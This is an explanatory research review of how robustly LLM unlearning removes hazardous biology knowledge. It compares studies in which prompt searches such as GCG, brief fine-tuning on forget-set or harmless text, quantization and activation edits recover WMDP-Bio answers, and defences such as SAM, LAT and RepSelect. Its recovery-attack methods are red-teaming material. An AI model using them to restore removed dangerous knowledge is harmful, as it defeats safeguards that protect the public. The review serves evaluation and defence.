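Excluding the two badly damaged models, gradient difference and TAR, the scores after tampering range from 57% for RMU, 18 points below the ceiling, to 71% for ELM, 4 points below it. A new prompt could exceed the ELM estimate by only about 4 points, so that estimate is almost certain to hold, but only because it is nearly as pessimistic as assuming the unlearning had no effect. The RMU estimate is more informative, but a new prompt has more room to exceed it.

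TAR is the only model for which tampering gives a much lower figure than the ceiling. It scored 36% after the best tampering attack, 39 points below the ceiling, so an untested prompt could still recover much more than the estimate. Because TAR trains against simulated fine-tuning, its resistance could mean that the knowledge is gone, or only that the model has learned to withstand fine-tuning. An estimate from fine-tuning would be most useful for models that resist fine-tuning, but the 65 models offer little evidence about these, since only nine were TAR models and the best TAR checkpoint from this study could hardly write.

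Suppose a developer will release a model only if its biology score stays below 40% under attack. All eight models pass under the five prompting attacks, where the highest score is RMU+LAT's 39%. Under tampering, every model except TAR fails, so a developer who relied on this conservative estimate would have no usable model to release.

Whether that is too strict depends on how likely somebody is to find a much better prompt. Casper argues that evaluators should use fine-tuning this way even for closed models, whose users can't reach the weights. He also proposes that resistance to brief fine-tuning could support a safety case for such a model, meaning a structured argument that it is safe enough to deploy. But in his account the best available defences withstand only dozens of fine-tuning examples. For now, the test is more useful for showing that a model might be unsafe than for showing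 that it is safe. A low score after fine-tuning would be encouraging, but a high score shows only that somebody with access to the weights can recover the knowledge, not that a prompt can.

### How little fine-tuning it took

The brief runs on biology text came in eight settings, some of which exceed the limits of 16 steps and 128 examples that Che and colleagues give in their main text:

| Setting | Biology text | Examples | Listed steps |
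|---|---|---|---|
| Full-1 | Forget set | 400 | 25 |
| Full-2 | Forget set | 64 | 16 |
| Full-3 | Harmless | 64 | 2 |
| Full-4 | Harmless | 64 | 1 |
| LoRA-1 | Forget set | 400 | 50 |
| LoRA-2 | Harmless | 400 | 50 |
| LoRA-3 | Forget set | 64 | 16 |
| LoRA-4 | Harmless | 64 | 16 |

A ninth setting, for unrelated fine-tuning on Wikitext, also used 400 examples and 50 steps, so four of the nine settings exceed both stated limits. The figure of 25 steps listed for Full-1 also seems wrong, because going through its 400 examples twice in batches of 16 would take 50 steps.

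Even 50 steps is a very short training run, so these differences don't change the overall conclusion. But if the 64-of-65 result depends partly on the longer runs, an evaluator who repeated the test and stopped at 16 steps might find more exceptions.

The most striking result came from updating all the weights just once, on 64 passages of harmless biology. The model's score rose by more than 25 points on six of the eight methods, which on WMDP-Bio means more than 300 additional correct answers. No passage was longer than 512 tokens, so the model saw at most 32,768 tokens, roughly the length of a short novella. One update on that little text, none of it from the forget set, is very unlikely to have taught the model so many answers. The knowledge must have been mostly intact and only slightly harder to reach after unlearning.

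Fine-tuning also took less computation than searching for prompts. Che and colleagues counted each attack's forward passes through the model and the backward passes that compute gradients. A GCG search took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes and between 10 and 50 backward passes. AutoPrompt took about half as many forward passes, PAIR took 1,920 and BEAST took 630. The researchers list between 1 and 16 passes in each direction for fine-tuning, although the 50-step runs must have needed more. The comparison is rough, as they note, because a pass over a batch of long passages takes more computation than a pass over a short prompt. Still, a lack of passes doesn't explain why the prompting attacks did worse than fine-tuning.

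The prompting attacks may have lost partly because their searches were short by the standards of prompt optimisation. The pass counts for GCG are consistent with a search of 10 to 50 rounds, with 512 candidate prompts per round. Li and colleagues ran their failed search against RMU for 2,500 steps, although it had to unlock only one question at a time. A longer search could only have raised the best prompting result or left it unchanged. The 64-of-65 result therefore compares brief fine-tuning with a modest effort at prompting, and doesn't show how fine-tuning would compare with months of a team's work on prompts.

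Evaluators can't assume that any brief fine-tuning run gives an upper estimate of what prompting can recover. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tested relearning on TOFU, a benchmark in which models learn facts about invented authors and then unlearn some of them. The strongest attack trained the model on a mixture of forgotten and retained examples. Attacks that used only one of these sources, or indirect substitutes for the forgotten examples, recovered far less. An evaluator who had run only one of the weaker attacks could have mistaken its result for an upper estimate.

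The choice of text also affected which unlearning method looked best. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that its proposed method had the lowest recovery in every test with the mixed text, but the ranking of methods was less stable under the weaker attacks. A developer could therefore make a method look more or less robust by changing the relearning attack.

These results seem to conflict with the single fine-tuning step on harmless biology, where text from outside the forget set was enough. One possible reason is that biology is a connected subject that appears throughout a model's original training, so training on one part of it may reactivate others, while facts about one invented author have little connection to facts about another. Neither study tested this explanation. Until someone does, an evaluator should fine-tune with several kinds of text, including the forget set where that is safe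 and available, and use the highest recovery as the estimate.

### A prompting attack that the defenders hadn't seen

All five prompting attacks were public, or easy to imagine, when Che and colleagues made their models. Developers worry more about attacks that no defender has heard of. The study's closest example is a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which only the co-authors from the institute knew. They ran it with the same data and general approach as the other prompting attacks, so it did not benefit from a larger set of questions.

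Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the institute's new attack on 60 of the 65 models. The best of the five public prompting attacks had beaten fine-tuning on only one model in the whole collection, so fine-tuning was a less reliable upper estimate for the new attack, though the pattern mostly held. If both comparisons used the same fine-tuning results, the institute's attack must have recovered more than any of the five public attacks on at least four models.

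This is direct evidence that whether the bound holds depends on which prompts people have tried. An evaluator who knew only the five public attacks would have counted 64 cases where it held. Including the private attack reduces the count to 59 or 60, depending on whether the earlier exception is among the five found with that attack. More attacks could lower the count further but not raise it, because each one might recover more than fine-tuning does.

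The increase from one exception to five is more or less worrying depending on which models were the exceptions and how far fine-tuning fell short. It would be more worrying if the five were thoroughly unlearned models from different methods. It would be less worrying if they were successive checkpoints from one training run, because a single unlearning method would have caused them all, or if they were lightly unlearned models on which both attacks came close to the original score. If the 65 models were independent, five exceptions would be compatible with a true exception rate of up to about 15%.

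An evaluator facing an unfamiliar prompting attack might use in-domain fine-tuning for a cautious upper estimate of how much the attack could recover. Pruning and unrelated fine-tuning are milder, but they still correlated with the private attack, so they give some indication of which models a new attack would affect most. Both methods are less dependable for a new attack than the results on the public attacks suggest.

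### A different test of biology

An upper estimate on WMDP-Bio is useful only if the score reflects the ability that the developer wants to limit. The institute's own biology test gives some indication of this. Its scores correlate with WMDP-Bio scores at 0.64, so a straight-line prediction accounts for about 41% of the variation on the institute's test. The rest comes from other sources, such as differences in subject matter or question style, or chance.

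Che and colleagues asked whether a model's recovery under tampering could help explain the rest. Comparing recovery directly with the institute's scores would have been misleading, because both depend on how much the model had unlearned.

To remove this effect, the researchers worked with residuals, which are the errors left over from the straight-line prediction. If $x_i$ is model $i$'s score on WMDP-Bio and $y_i$ its score on the institute's test, the residual is

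$$e_i = y_i - (a + b\,x_i)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the intercept and slope of the fitted line. Suppose the line predicts that a model with 40% on WMDP-Bio will score 50% on the institute's test, and the model actually scores 56%. Its residual is +6 points. If tampering had exposed knowledge that WMDP-Bio missed, models with a high recovery would tend to have positive residuals.

The correlation was weak except for pruning and unrelated fine-tuning. A developer can't assume that a model's recovery on multiple-choice questions shows whether it could help with dangerous laboratory work.

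This experiment compared recovery on WMDP-Bio with the models' scores on the institute's test, not with how far an attack raised those scores, so it didn't test whether fine-tuning is an upper estimate on the institute's test. Fine-tuning could plausibly be a better upper estimate there, because it can restore broad knowledge of a field. It could also be a worse one if the institute's questions require longer reasoning or written answers, which a few steps of training on biology passages might disrupt. To find out, an evaluator would have to run both the prompting and fine-tuning attacks, give each model the institute's test after each attack, and count again how often fine-tuning recovered more.

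## Twelve unlearning methods: prompting compared with related and unrelated fine-tuning

Among the 65 unlearned models, recovery under prompting followed recovery under unrelated fine-tuning more closely than recovery under fine-tuning on biology text. Fan and colleagues found the reverse when they compared the same kinds of attack on twelve unlearning methods, in a benchmark first posted in October 2025. The methods that withstood prompting were mostly the ones that withstood relearning, and unrelated fine-tuning was a poorer guide. The two studies therefore support opposite choices of which kind of fine-tuning an evaluator should use to predict the success of prompting.

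### Three families of unlearning method

All twelve methods start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Che and colleagues also used. Fan and colleagues group the methods by how each changes the model's treatment of the forget text.

| Family | Methods |
|---|---|
| Divergence-driven optimisation | Gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM |
| Representation misalignment | RMU, RR, RMU+LAT, TAR |
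| Rejection-based unlearning | ELM, DPO, IDK+AP |

SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. SAM and IRM are additions to unlearning methods. Like LAT and TAR, they aim to make unlearning harder to reverse.

Divergence-driven methods train the model until its predictions on the forget text are far from the original model's. They don't specify what it should predict instead. NPO, for instance, uses the forget term

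$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the unlearned and original models give to the text $y$ after the input $x$, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. Differentiating shows that each example pushes the model with a weight of $2\sigma(\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}))$. The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes less probable. Plain gradient ascent has no such brake, and often wrecks the model.

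Representation misalignment changes the model's hidden activations on the forget text so that they no longer resemble the original ones. RMU does this by minimising $\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2$, where $M_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random vector and $c$ is its scale.

Rejection-based methods train the model to give a substitute answer, such as "I don't know", to questions about the forgotten subject. DPO rewards the model for preferring the refusal to the true answer. IDK+AP trains directly on refusals and rewards normal answers to questions on other subjects. ELM trains the model to match the predictions the original model makes when a preamble describes it as a novice in bioweapons.

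### How long each attack ran

Unlearning mostly took 125 steps on four passages each. For relearning, Fan and colleagues trained each unlearned model for 100 steps on four passages from the forget set, nearly as much training as the unlearning.

Each run of unrelated fine-tuning lasted 250 steps of 32 examples, for a total of 8,000 examples, twenty times as many as relearning. There were separate runs on three datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SST-2 (film-review sentences to label as positive or negative), and MNLI (pairs of sentences for which the model judges whether one follows from the other).

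The prompting attack was a strengthened version of GCG, the gradient-guided search for odd strings of tokens. The researchers also quantized the models to 8 and 4 bits. They measured robustness by the WMDP-Bio score after an attack, with lower scores meaning more robust, rather than by how many points the attack added.

### Prompting results follow relearning results

Fan and colleagues plotted each method's score under prompting against its scores after relearning and after unrelated fine-tuning. The prompting scores correlated more closely with the relearning scores. That correlation is positive, so a method that still scored low after training on the forget set usually scored low under the optimised prompts too.

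Without special hardening, the divergence-driven methods generally withstood both relearning and prompting better than the representation methods. Results varied more among the rejection-based methods. Prompting hardly changed IDK+AP's score, but ELM had almost no resistance to it. DPO withstood unrelated fine-tuning best of the three but wasn't the best against relearning.

The result for ELM is probably not specific to one prompt search, because ELM also had the largest recovery from prompting among the eight best checkpoints in the 65-model study. This may be because ELM trains the model to behave as though a certain preamble were always present, and another preamble may cancel the effect. But learning a substitute answer can't fully explain the recovery, since IDK+AP also trains the model to give one, and prompting recovered little from it. That may be because IDK+AP damaged general ability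 far more than DPO did.

Twelve methods are enough to detect a strong correlation, but hardly enough to show that one correlation is stronger than another. A single correlation is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 0.58. Showing that relearning is a better guide to prompting than unrelated fine-tuning is requires a significant difference between two correlations. Suppose prompting correlated at 0.8 with relearning, and relearning correlated at 0.4 with unrelated fine-tuning. By Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, the difference would be significant only if prompting's correlation with unrelated fine-tuning were below 0.3.

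Many of the twelve methods are also closely related. Four are versions of NPO, and RR, RMU+LAT and TAR all build on RMU. Except for RMU+LAT, the hardened designs did better than their parent methods against relearning, unrelated fine-tuning and prompts. A few models that resist every attack will raise the correlation between any two attacks. NPO+IRM also had an advantage against unrelated fine-tuning, because its unlearning used 48 GSM8K problems at every step and GSM8K was then one of the three tests of that attack.

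### NPO against RMU

NPO and RMU show the clearest reversal. NPO withstood relearning better, but RMU withstood unrelated fine-tuning better on multiple-choice scores. Fan and colleagues repeated this comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger open model from Alibaba, to see whether the reversal was specific to Llama.

| Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio before attack | 36% | 32% |
| WMDP-Bio after relearning | 69% | 79% |
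| WMDP-Bio after training on GSM8K | 60% | 32% |
| WMDP-Bio after training on MNLI | 70% | 35% |
| WMDP-Bio after training on SST-2 | 53% | 36% |
| WMDP-Bio after quantization | 36% | 29% |
| MMLU before attack | 72% | 76% |
| GSM8K before attack | 0% | 90% |

Relearning recovered 33 points from NPO and 47 from RMU. Unrelated fine-tuning recovered 17 to 34 points from NPO and at most 4 from RMU. An evaluator who tested only on mathematics problems would conclude that RMU had removed the knowledge, although training on the forget set raised the RMU model's score to 79%.

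The table also contains an exception to Fan and colleagues' claim that, for Llama, relearning is the worst case of the two kinds of fine-tuning. On NPO, training on MNLI brought the score to 70% and relearning brought it to 69%. The difference is negligible, so fine-tuning on unrelated text can recover as much as fine-tuning on the forgotten material.

The RMU half of the reversal did not appear in an independent test. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small project from an AI safety course, fine-tuned six public unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. The RMU model's score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, regaining about 92% of what it had lost, while the NPO model's score rose from 26.8% to 49.3%. RMU was therefore less resistant than NPO to unrelated fine-tuning, since its score rose by 19 points more.

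The RMU model in that test came from Scale AI, so its training settings may have differed from those of the benchmark's RMU model. The fine-tuning may have differed too. Either way, an evaluator can't predict from the name of an unlearning method alone how a particular model will respond to unrelated fine-tuning. In the benchmark, prompting breaks RMU but unrelated fine-tuning has little effect on it, which weakens the correlation between those two attacks. The correlation would have been stronger if RMU had also scored 69.5% after GSM8K fine-tuning in the benchmark.

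Another attack in the same project changed the order of the two methods again. For each unlearned model, the project's author computed the average difference between its activations on forget-set prompts and the original model's, then removed that direction from the model as it ran. NPO regained 30 points and RMU 26. IDK+AP regained only 7 points this way and 5 from the mathematics problems, so for this method at least, the results of two quite different attacks and of the benchmark's prompts all suggest that it is hard to reverse.

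### Why the two studies might disagree

The two studies give the same names to rather different experiments.

| | Che and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 64 checkpoints from eight training runs, plus one public model | One model from each of twelve methods |
| Measure | Points gained | Score after the attack |
| Fine-tuning on related text | 1 to 50 steps on the forget set or harmless biology | 100 steps on the forget set |
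| Unrelated fine-tuning | 50 steps on 400 Wikitext passages | 250 steps on 8,000 examples, for each of three datasets |
| Prompting | Best of five attacks | One gradient-guided search |

The choice of methods probably explains why unrelated fine-tuning correlated more strongly with prompting than related fine-tuning did in the 65-model study, since half-unlearned checkpoints can't. Only six methods appear in both studies: gradient difference, RMU, RMU+LAT, RR, TAR and ELM. The four versions of NPO make up a third of the benchmark and are absent from the 65 models. If NPO is unusual in resisting prompts but not unrelated fine-tuning, including it would lower the correlation between those two attacks.

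Comparing only the six shared methods would be a direct but weak check, because with six models a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant.

Measuring an attack by the model's final score instead of its gain can change which model looks weakest. After prompting in the 65-model study, the best RMU+LAT checkpoint scored one point higher than the best ELM checkpoint, but the ELM checkpoint had gained twice as many points. Across that study's eight best checkpoints, the correlation between prompting and tampering is 0.41 for gains and about 0.26 for final scores.

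Final scores also share a component, because each contains the score $S$ that the model had before any attack. If attacks A and B recover $R_A$ and $R_B$, the covariance of the final scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) + \mathrm{Cov}(S,R_A) + \mathrm{Cov}(S,R_B) + \mathrm{Cov}(R_A,R_B)$$

When both attacks are weak, the final scores depend mostly on the scores before the attack, so they correlate even if the gains don't. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) treats a strong linear correlation between scores before and after an attack as the mark of a good metric, but the same correlation makes it harder to compare attacks. Relearning generally moved scores furthest in the benchmark, so the shared starting scores should have made prompting correlate more strongly with the milder, unrelated fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues found the opposite, so their choice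 of measure probably didn't create the result.

The most important difference between the studies is probably what each called unrelated fine-tuning, because that alone could reverse the answer. In the 65-model study, it was a mild disturbance that behaved like pruning. Training on 8,000 mathematics problems changes the model substantially and may undo unlearning for different reasons. If so, both findings could be right, because a mild disturbance would indicate which models are vulnerable to prompting, while heavy retraining on another task would not.

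The use of a single prompting attack leaves more room for disagreement than the strong correlations among prompts suggest. If two prompting attacks correlate at $r_{12}$, and one of them correlates at $r_{13}$ with unrelated fine-tuning, then the other's correlation with unrelated fine-tuning can lie anywhere within

$$r_{12}\,r_{13} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{13}^2)}$$

Suppose one prompting attack correlates at 0.5 with unrelated fine-tuning. If a second prompting attack correlates with the first at 0.97, the highest such figure in the 65-model study, its correlation with unrelated fine-tuning must lie between 0.27 and 0.70. If the two prompting attacks correlate at 0.78, the lowest figure in that study, the range is −0.15 to 0.93. The gradient-free prompts grouped with unrelated fine-tuning in the 65-model study, but the benchmark's only prompting attack uses gradients.

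### Shared data or damaged models

Fan and colleagues attribute their finding to the data the attacks use. Relearning trains on the forget set, and the prompt search also uses material from the forgotten subject, so both search for the worst case within that subject. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems uses no material from it.

This fits their own results but not those of Che and colleagues. Their prompt searches and in-domain fine-tuning both used biology material, yet the relationship between the two was the weakest in the study. Evidently, two attacks can share a subject without succeeding on the same models.

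Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that training on public medical articles could bring back harmful knowledge, so text can be useful to an attacker without coming from the forget set. An evaluator could test the explanation better by fine-tuning the same models for the same number of steps on the forget set, medical articles, chemistry and mathematics. If shared data is the reason, the fine-tuning results should agree less with the prompting results as the training text moves further from biology.

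Prompting and relearning may instead agree because both attacks fail on models that unlearning has broken. Fan and colleagues suggest that, for the divergence-driven methods, poor text generation may keep prompts from drawing out knowledge that remains in the models. A broken model would score low under prompting, and 100 steps of relearning might not repair it either.

The Qwen results show that a damaged model can still be vulnerable to some attacks. The NPO model scored 0% on GSM8K before the attack, so it could no longer write out a solution, yet fine-tuning on each of the three unrelated datasets brought back biology answers. MNLI brought back the most even though its answers are single labels, so practice at writing can't be the main reason for the recovery.

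The size of the training signal could explain the difference between RMU and NPO. RMU already solved 90% of the mathematics problems, so further training on them would have changed its weights little. NPO solved none, and the larger corrections it needed may have reversed some of the unlearning. The gradient-difference model in *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* fits this explanation. Training on GSM8K raised its biology score from 26.4% to 54.1% and its MMLU score from 24.9% to 54.7%, so it was regaining its abilities in general. The RMU model in the same project is a problem for this explanation, because it scored 62.5% on MMLU before the training and still regained more biology knowledge than any other model.

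Damage to the models therefore probably explains part of the agreement between prompting and relearning. An evaluator can reduce its influence by excluding models that can no longer write, but with only twelve methods, this would make the remaining correlation even less certain.

### Answers in the model's own words

Multiple-choice scores don't measure whether a model that picks the right letter after an attack can also explain the answer. Fan and colleagues therefore added an entailment score. The model writes an answer, and a second model judges whether the correct answer follows from it. The score is the share of answers that pass. Two examples in the prompt show the expected format, a letter followed by the text of the option, so the test is less open-ended than a conversation.

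Before any attack on Qwen, NPO had a lower entailment score than RMU (28% against 34%) but a higher multiple-choice score. On Llama, relearning and unrelated fine-tuning also raised entailment scores, so the recovery there wasn't limited to multiple-choice answers. But both the comparison of prompting with the two kinds of fine-tuning and the reversal between NPO and RMU are based on multiple-choice scores.

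Repeating the comparison with entailment scores would help, but damaged models would still be a problem. Gibberish doesn't entail the correct answer, so a model that has the knowledge but can't write coherently gets the same low score as one that has lost the knowledge. The comparison also needs a test such as GSM8K or IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions.

*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined what the RMU model wrote on questions where removing the activation direction had changed its answer. The reasoning supported the correct answer in 40% of cases. In another 23%, the model chose the right letter but its text didn't support it, and in 37% the explanation was contradictory or incoherent. Contradictions were equally common on questions the model had answered correctly all along, so most of the incoherence came from the unlearned model rather than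 the attack. The samples were small, but these results are a reason to treat a 26-point recovery as an upper estimate of the usable knowledge recovered.

### Quantization

Quantization gives the model no text, so it shares no data with other attacks. Fan and colleagues tested it on WMDP-Bio and on MUSE Books, a benchmark for forgetting the contents of books. The MUSE figures measure how much the model still knows about the books it should forget and the material it should keep.

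| Test | Method | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, forgotten books | NPO | 2.10 | 2.12 | 30.30 |
| MUSE, retained material | NPO | 55.31 | 52.89 | 48.79 |
| MUSE, forgotten books | RMU | 24.44 | 24.06 | 8.16 |
| MUSE, retained material | RMU | 59.55 | 55.80 | 25.84 |
| WMDP-Bio | NPO | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| MMLU | NPO | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| WMDP-Bio | RMU | 27% | 27% | 26% |
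| MMLU | RMU | 60% | 59% | 56% |

When quantized to 4 bits, the NPO model truly recovered knowledge of the forgotten books, while its knowledge of the retained material declined slightly. The RMU model appeared to forget the books more thoroughly, but its score fell by 57% on the retained material and 67% on the forgotten books, so quantization had mostly made it worse at everything.

On WMDP-Bio, neither method recovered anything at either precision. Quantization can't rank models there because its results hardly vary, which leaves little for another attack to correlate with. It also doesn't work as a conservative estimate. On Qwen, relearning recovered 33 points from NPO and 47 from RMU, while quantization recovered nothing from either.

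*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested how robust unlearning metrics are to attacks and found a similar gap on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. For ROUGE, which scores an answer by its overlap with a reference text, the paper reports a robustness of 0.93 to quantization and 0.48 to relearning, where a higher value means that the attack changed the metric's result less. Because relearning trains the model on the forget set again, the paper compares each unlearned model's progress with that of a model that had never learned the material. Many unlearned models learned it faster, which is evidence that they still held some knowledge that quantization had not revealed.

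## Hardening a model against one attack and testing it with another

The fact that two attacks succeed on the same models doesn't show that stopping one would stop the other. To test that, researchers have to change a model's resistance themselves. They unlearn the same model twice, once in the ordinary way and once with an addition meant to withstand attack A, and then run attack B on both versions. Any clear difference in what B recovers comes from the addition, whereas a correlation across existing models could come from how much knowledge each model had left to regain.

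For an ordinary version $m$ and a hardened version $m'$, the protection in points is

$$\Delta_A = R_A(m) - R_A(m'), \qquad \Delta_B = R_B(m) - R_B(m')$$

Protection carries over when hardening against attack A makes both $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ positive. A $\Delta_B$ near zero is informative only if $\Delta_A$ is clearly above zero, because hardening that doesn't protect against A leaves no protection to carry over to B. The two versions also need similar general ability, since damage to the hardened model could otherwise be mistaken for protection.

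In the experiments so far, hardening a model against relearning usually helped against other kinds of fine-tuning. There is less evidence that it helps against prompts. Hardening against disturbed activations did not help against either fine-tuning or prompts.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

In a separate paper from the twelve-method benchmark, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, hardened unlearned models against small changes to their weights. They used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training technique that other researchers had developed to help models generalise. It turns unlearning into a contest between two steps:

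$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The inner step looks for the change $\delta$ to the weights, no longer than $\rho$, that would undo the most forgetting. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model still forgets after that change. Solving the inner step exactly would take too much computation. Over a short distance the forget loss is nearly a straight slope, so the worst change is roughly a step of length $\rho$ directly uphill:

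$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2}$$

At each training step, the researchers shift the weights by $\delta^*$, compute the forget gradient there, compute the retain gradient at the original weights, and update the original weights with both. The shifted loss is approximately

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta^*) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2$$

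so SAM adds a penalty for steepness. In a flat region, a small change to the weights barely affects the forgetting. But $\delta^*$ is a single step, with $\rho$ set to 0.01, while relearning takes many steps and can move the weights much further. Relearning is therefore a harder test than the one SAM simulates.

Fan and colleagues unlearned biology from Zephyr-7B and then retrained it on 20 to 60 passages from the forget set, averaging the results over five random choices of passages. The table gives recovery on WMDP-Bio in points, calculated from their scores. Random smoothing averages over random changes instead of using SAM's worst-case change.

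| Model | Before attack | 20 passages, once | 60 passages, once | 20 passages, three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 17 | 37 | 37 |
| NPO + SAM | 26% | 4 | 29 | 15 |
| NPO + random smoothing | 26% | 9 | 33 | 32 |
| Gradient difference | 27% | 28 | 37 | 37 |
| Gradient difference + SAM | 28% | 7 | 28 | 19 |
| RMU | 34% | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| RMU + SAM | 34% | 24 | 26 | 25 |

SAM protected NPO by 13 points against one pass over 20 passages and by 22 points against three passes over the same passages. Against 60 different passages, it protected NPO by only 8 points, so new text defeated the defence better than repetition did. SAM barely changed general ability, with MMLU at 44% for NPO alone and 42% with SAM, though both models had lost about 15 points to unlearning.

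The protection also held for text from other fields. After training on 60 news articles, mathematics problems or film-review sentences, the NPO model with SAM always recovered less than the one without it. These attacks are fairly similar to the simulated attack, because they also change the weights by gradient descent.

Prompts are a more demanding test because they don't change the weights. The researchers used the same strengthened GCG search as the twelve-method benchmark. They report, without giving numbers, that it recovered a significant amount from plain NPO and nothing from NPO with SAM. NPO with SAM also withstood prompts better than plain NPO in the benchmark.

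Random smoothing also withstood the prompts completely, but it gave NPO only 5 points of protection against three passes of relearning. If resistance to relearning had stopped the prompts, random smoothing should have done noticeably worse than SAM against them. Smoothing the weights may therefore protect against the two attacks for different reasons.

Fan and colleagues offer an explanation based on the first words of the answer. They used KL divergence to measure how much the unlearned and original models' predictions differed at each output token. With plain NPO, the difference was small at the first few tokens, so the model began its answers much as it had before unlearning. A prompt that gets the model to begin correctly may then bring out the rest of the answer. With SAM, the predictions differed from the first token onwards.

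This fits the results but doesn't test the explanation. A test would require changing the first few tokens by some means other than smoothing. The multiple-choice format may also exaggerate the benefit. On WMDP-Bio the whole answer is one letter, so a defence that mainly alters the first token could do better there than in a conversation.

### When sharpness-aware unlearning failed

Later papers had less success with SAM. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, report that a model unlearned using NPO with SAM collapses, losing its general usefulness, both during long unlearning runs and during relearning. Two other groups found that SAM gave little or no protection against relearning itself.

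| Study | Model or benchmark | Relearning attack | Effect of SAM on NPO or other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, WMDP-Bio | 20 to 60 passages, one to three passes | 8 to 23 points less recovery from NPO |
| Yan and colleagues | MUSE (books and news) | Random part of the forget set, with plain NPO reversed after more than 100 steps | Collapse |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, three forget sets | 80% of the forgotten facts, with the test on the other 20% | Small and inconsistent gains, often with a loss of general ability |

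Yan and colleagues report a loss of general ability, while Fan and colleagues report how much forgotten knowledge returned, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Fan and colleagues publish general ability only for the models before relearning, so their figures wouldn't show a later collapse. A collapsed model would also look robust on their measure, but that can't explain all their results, because the NPO model with SAM scored 55% on biology after relearning on 60 passages, far above guessing.

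The attacks also differed in length. The biology attacks in the sharpness-aware study processed at most 60 examples in total, so they made at most 60 updates. Relearning on MUSE-News took more than 100 steps to reverse plain NPO.

Both groups did use MUSE, where their results are easier to reconcile. On MUSE Books, Fan and colleagues found that SAM lowered the model's score after relearning from 67.5 to 58.4 for reproducing exact text and from 45.3 to 38.3 for knowledge of the books. But before the attack, the hardened model scored 35.5 on the retained material, compared with 67.0 for the original model. Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered that score to 23.9. Yan and colleagues tracked the same kind of score during unlearning and saw it fall to nearly zero after a certain number of steps. The choice of when to stop unlearning could therefore determine whether SAM appears to work or to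 break the model.

Yan and colleagues' alternative uses one defence for each kind of attack. For prompts, they train a small classifier to tell forget-set activations from harmless ones. While training it, they disturb each activation $z$ in the direction that most increases the classifier's error:

$$z_{\text{adv}} = z + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of that error and $\varepsilon$ limits the disturbance. They then train the language model until the classifier places its forget-set activations firmly on the harmless side. For relearning, they use SAM. They report better resistance to both kinds of attack than earlier methods achieved, but they trained against both, so this isn't evidence that protection carries over from one to the other.

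### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) has the same two-step structure as SAM but disturbs hidden activations instead of weights, so it prepares a model for an activation attack. Fine-tuning and prompting can also change activations, so a defence against the worst activation disturbance might protect against both kinds of attack.

There is no sign that adding LAT to RMU helped. In the 65-model study, the best RMU checkpoints with and without LAT differed in recovery by only one point under either prompting or tampering, a meaningless difference with one checkpoint of each kind. As a share of the biology knowledge each model had lost, tampering restored 84% with LAT and 70% without it, while prompting restored about 18% in both cases. In the twelve-method benchmark, RMU with LAT also did not consistently outperform plain RMU.

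One possible reason is that the simulated disturbance covers too little of the model. RMU changes weights only in layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, while relearning can change all 32 layers. Fan and colleagues blame this mismatch for RMU's poor resistance to relearning. In one of their experiments, RMU resisted relearning better when SAM simulated changes in layers 1 to 7 instead of only 5 to 7. Even so, SAM protected RMU by only 3 to 5 points in the relearning tests. RMU may be hard to protect whether the defence disturbs weights or activations.

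These results don't show whether LAT made RMU better at resisting activation attacks. The tampering figures are for the strongest attack on each model, which was probably in-domain fine-tuning. If LAT failed against activation attacks too, the study would provide little evidence about whether protection against one attack carries over to others. An evaluator would need to compare how well embedding and latent attacks work on RMU with and without LAT before concluding that LAT protected against activation attacks but not against others.

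### RepSelect: keeping unlearning away from the directions that relearning restores

Instead of simulating an attack, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, choose which directions in the weights unlearning may change. They first train a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set to bring out the unwanted knowledge. With the adapter active, they add up the gradients over the whole forget set and split the result into directions, ordered by their singular values (a measure of each direction's strength). They shrink the 512 strongest directions and apply what remains in a single update. For an activation $a$, the shrinking is

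$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a, v_i\rangle v_i$$

where $v_i$ is a direction, $\lambda_i$ its singular value and $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest of the $k$ values. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest of them keeps a tenth of its component.

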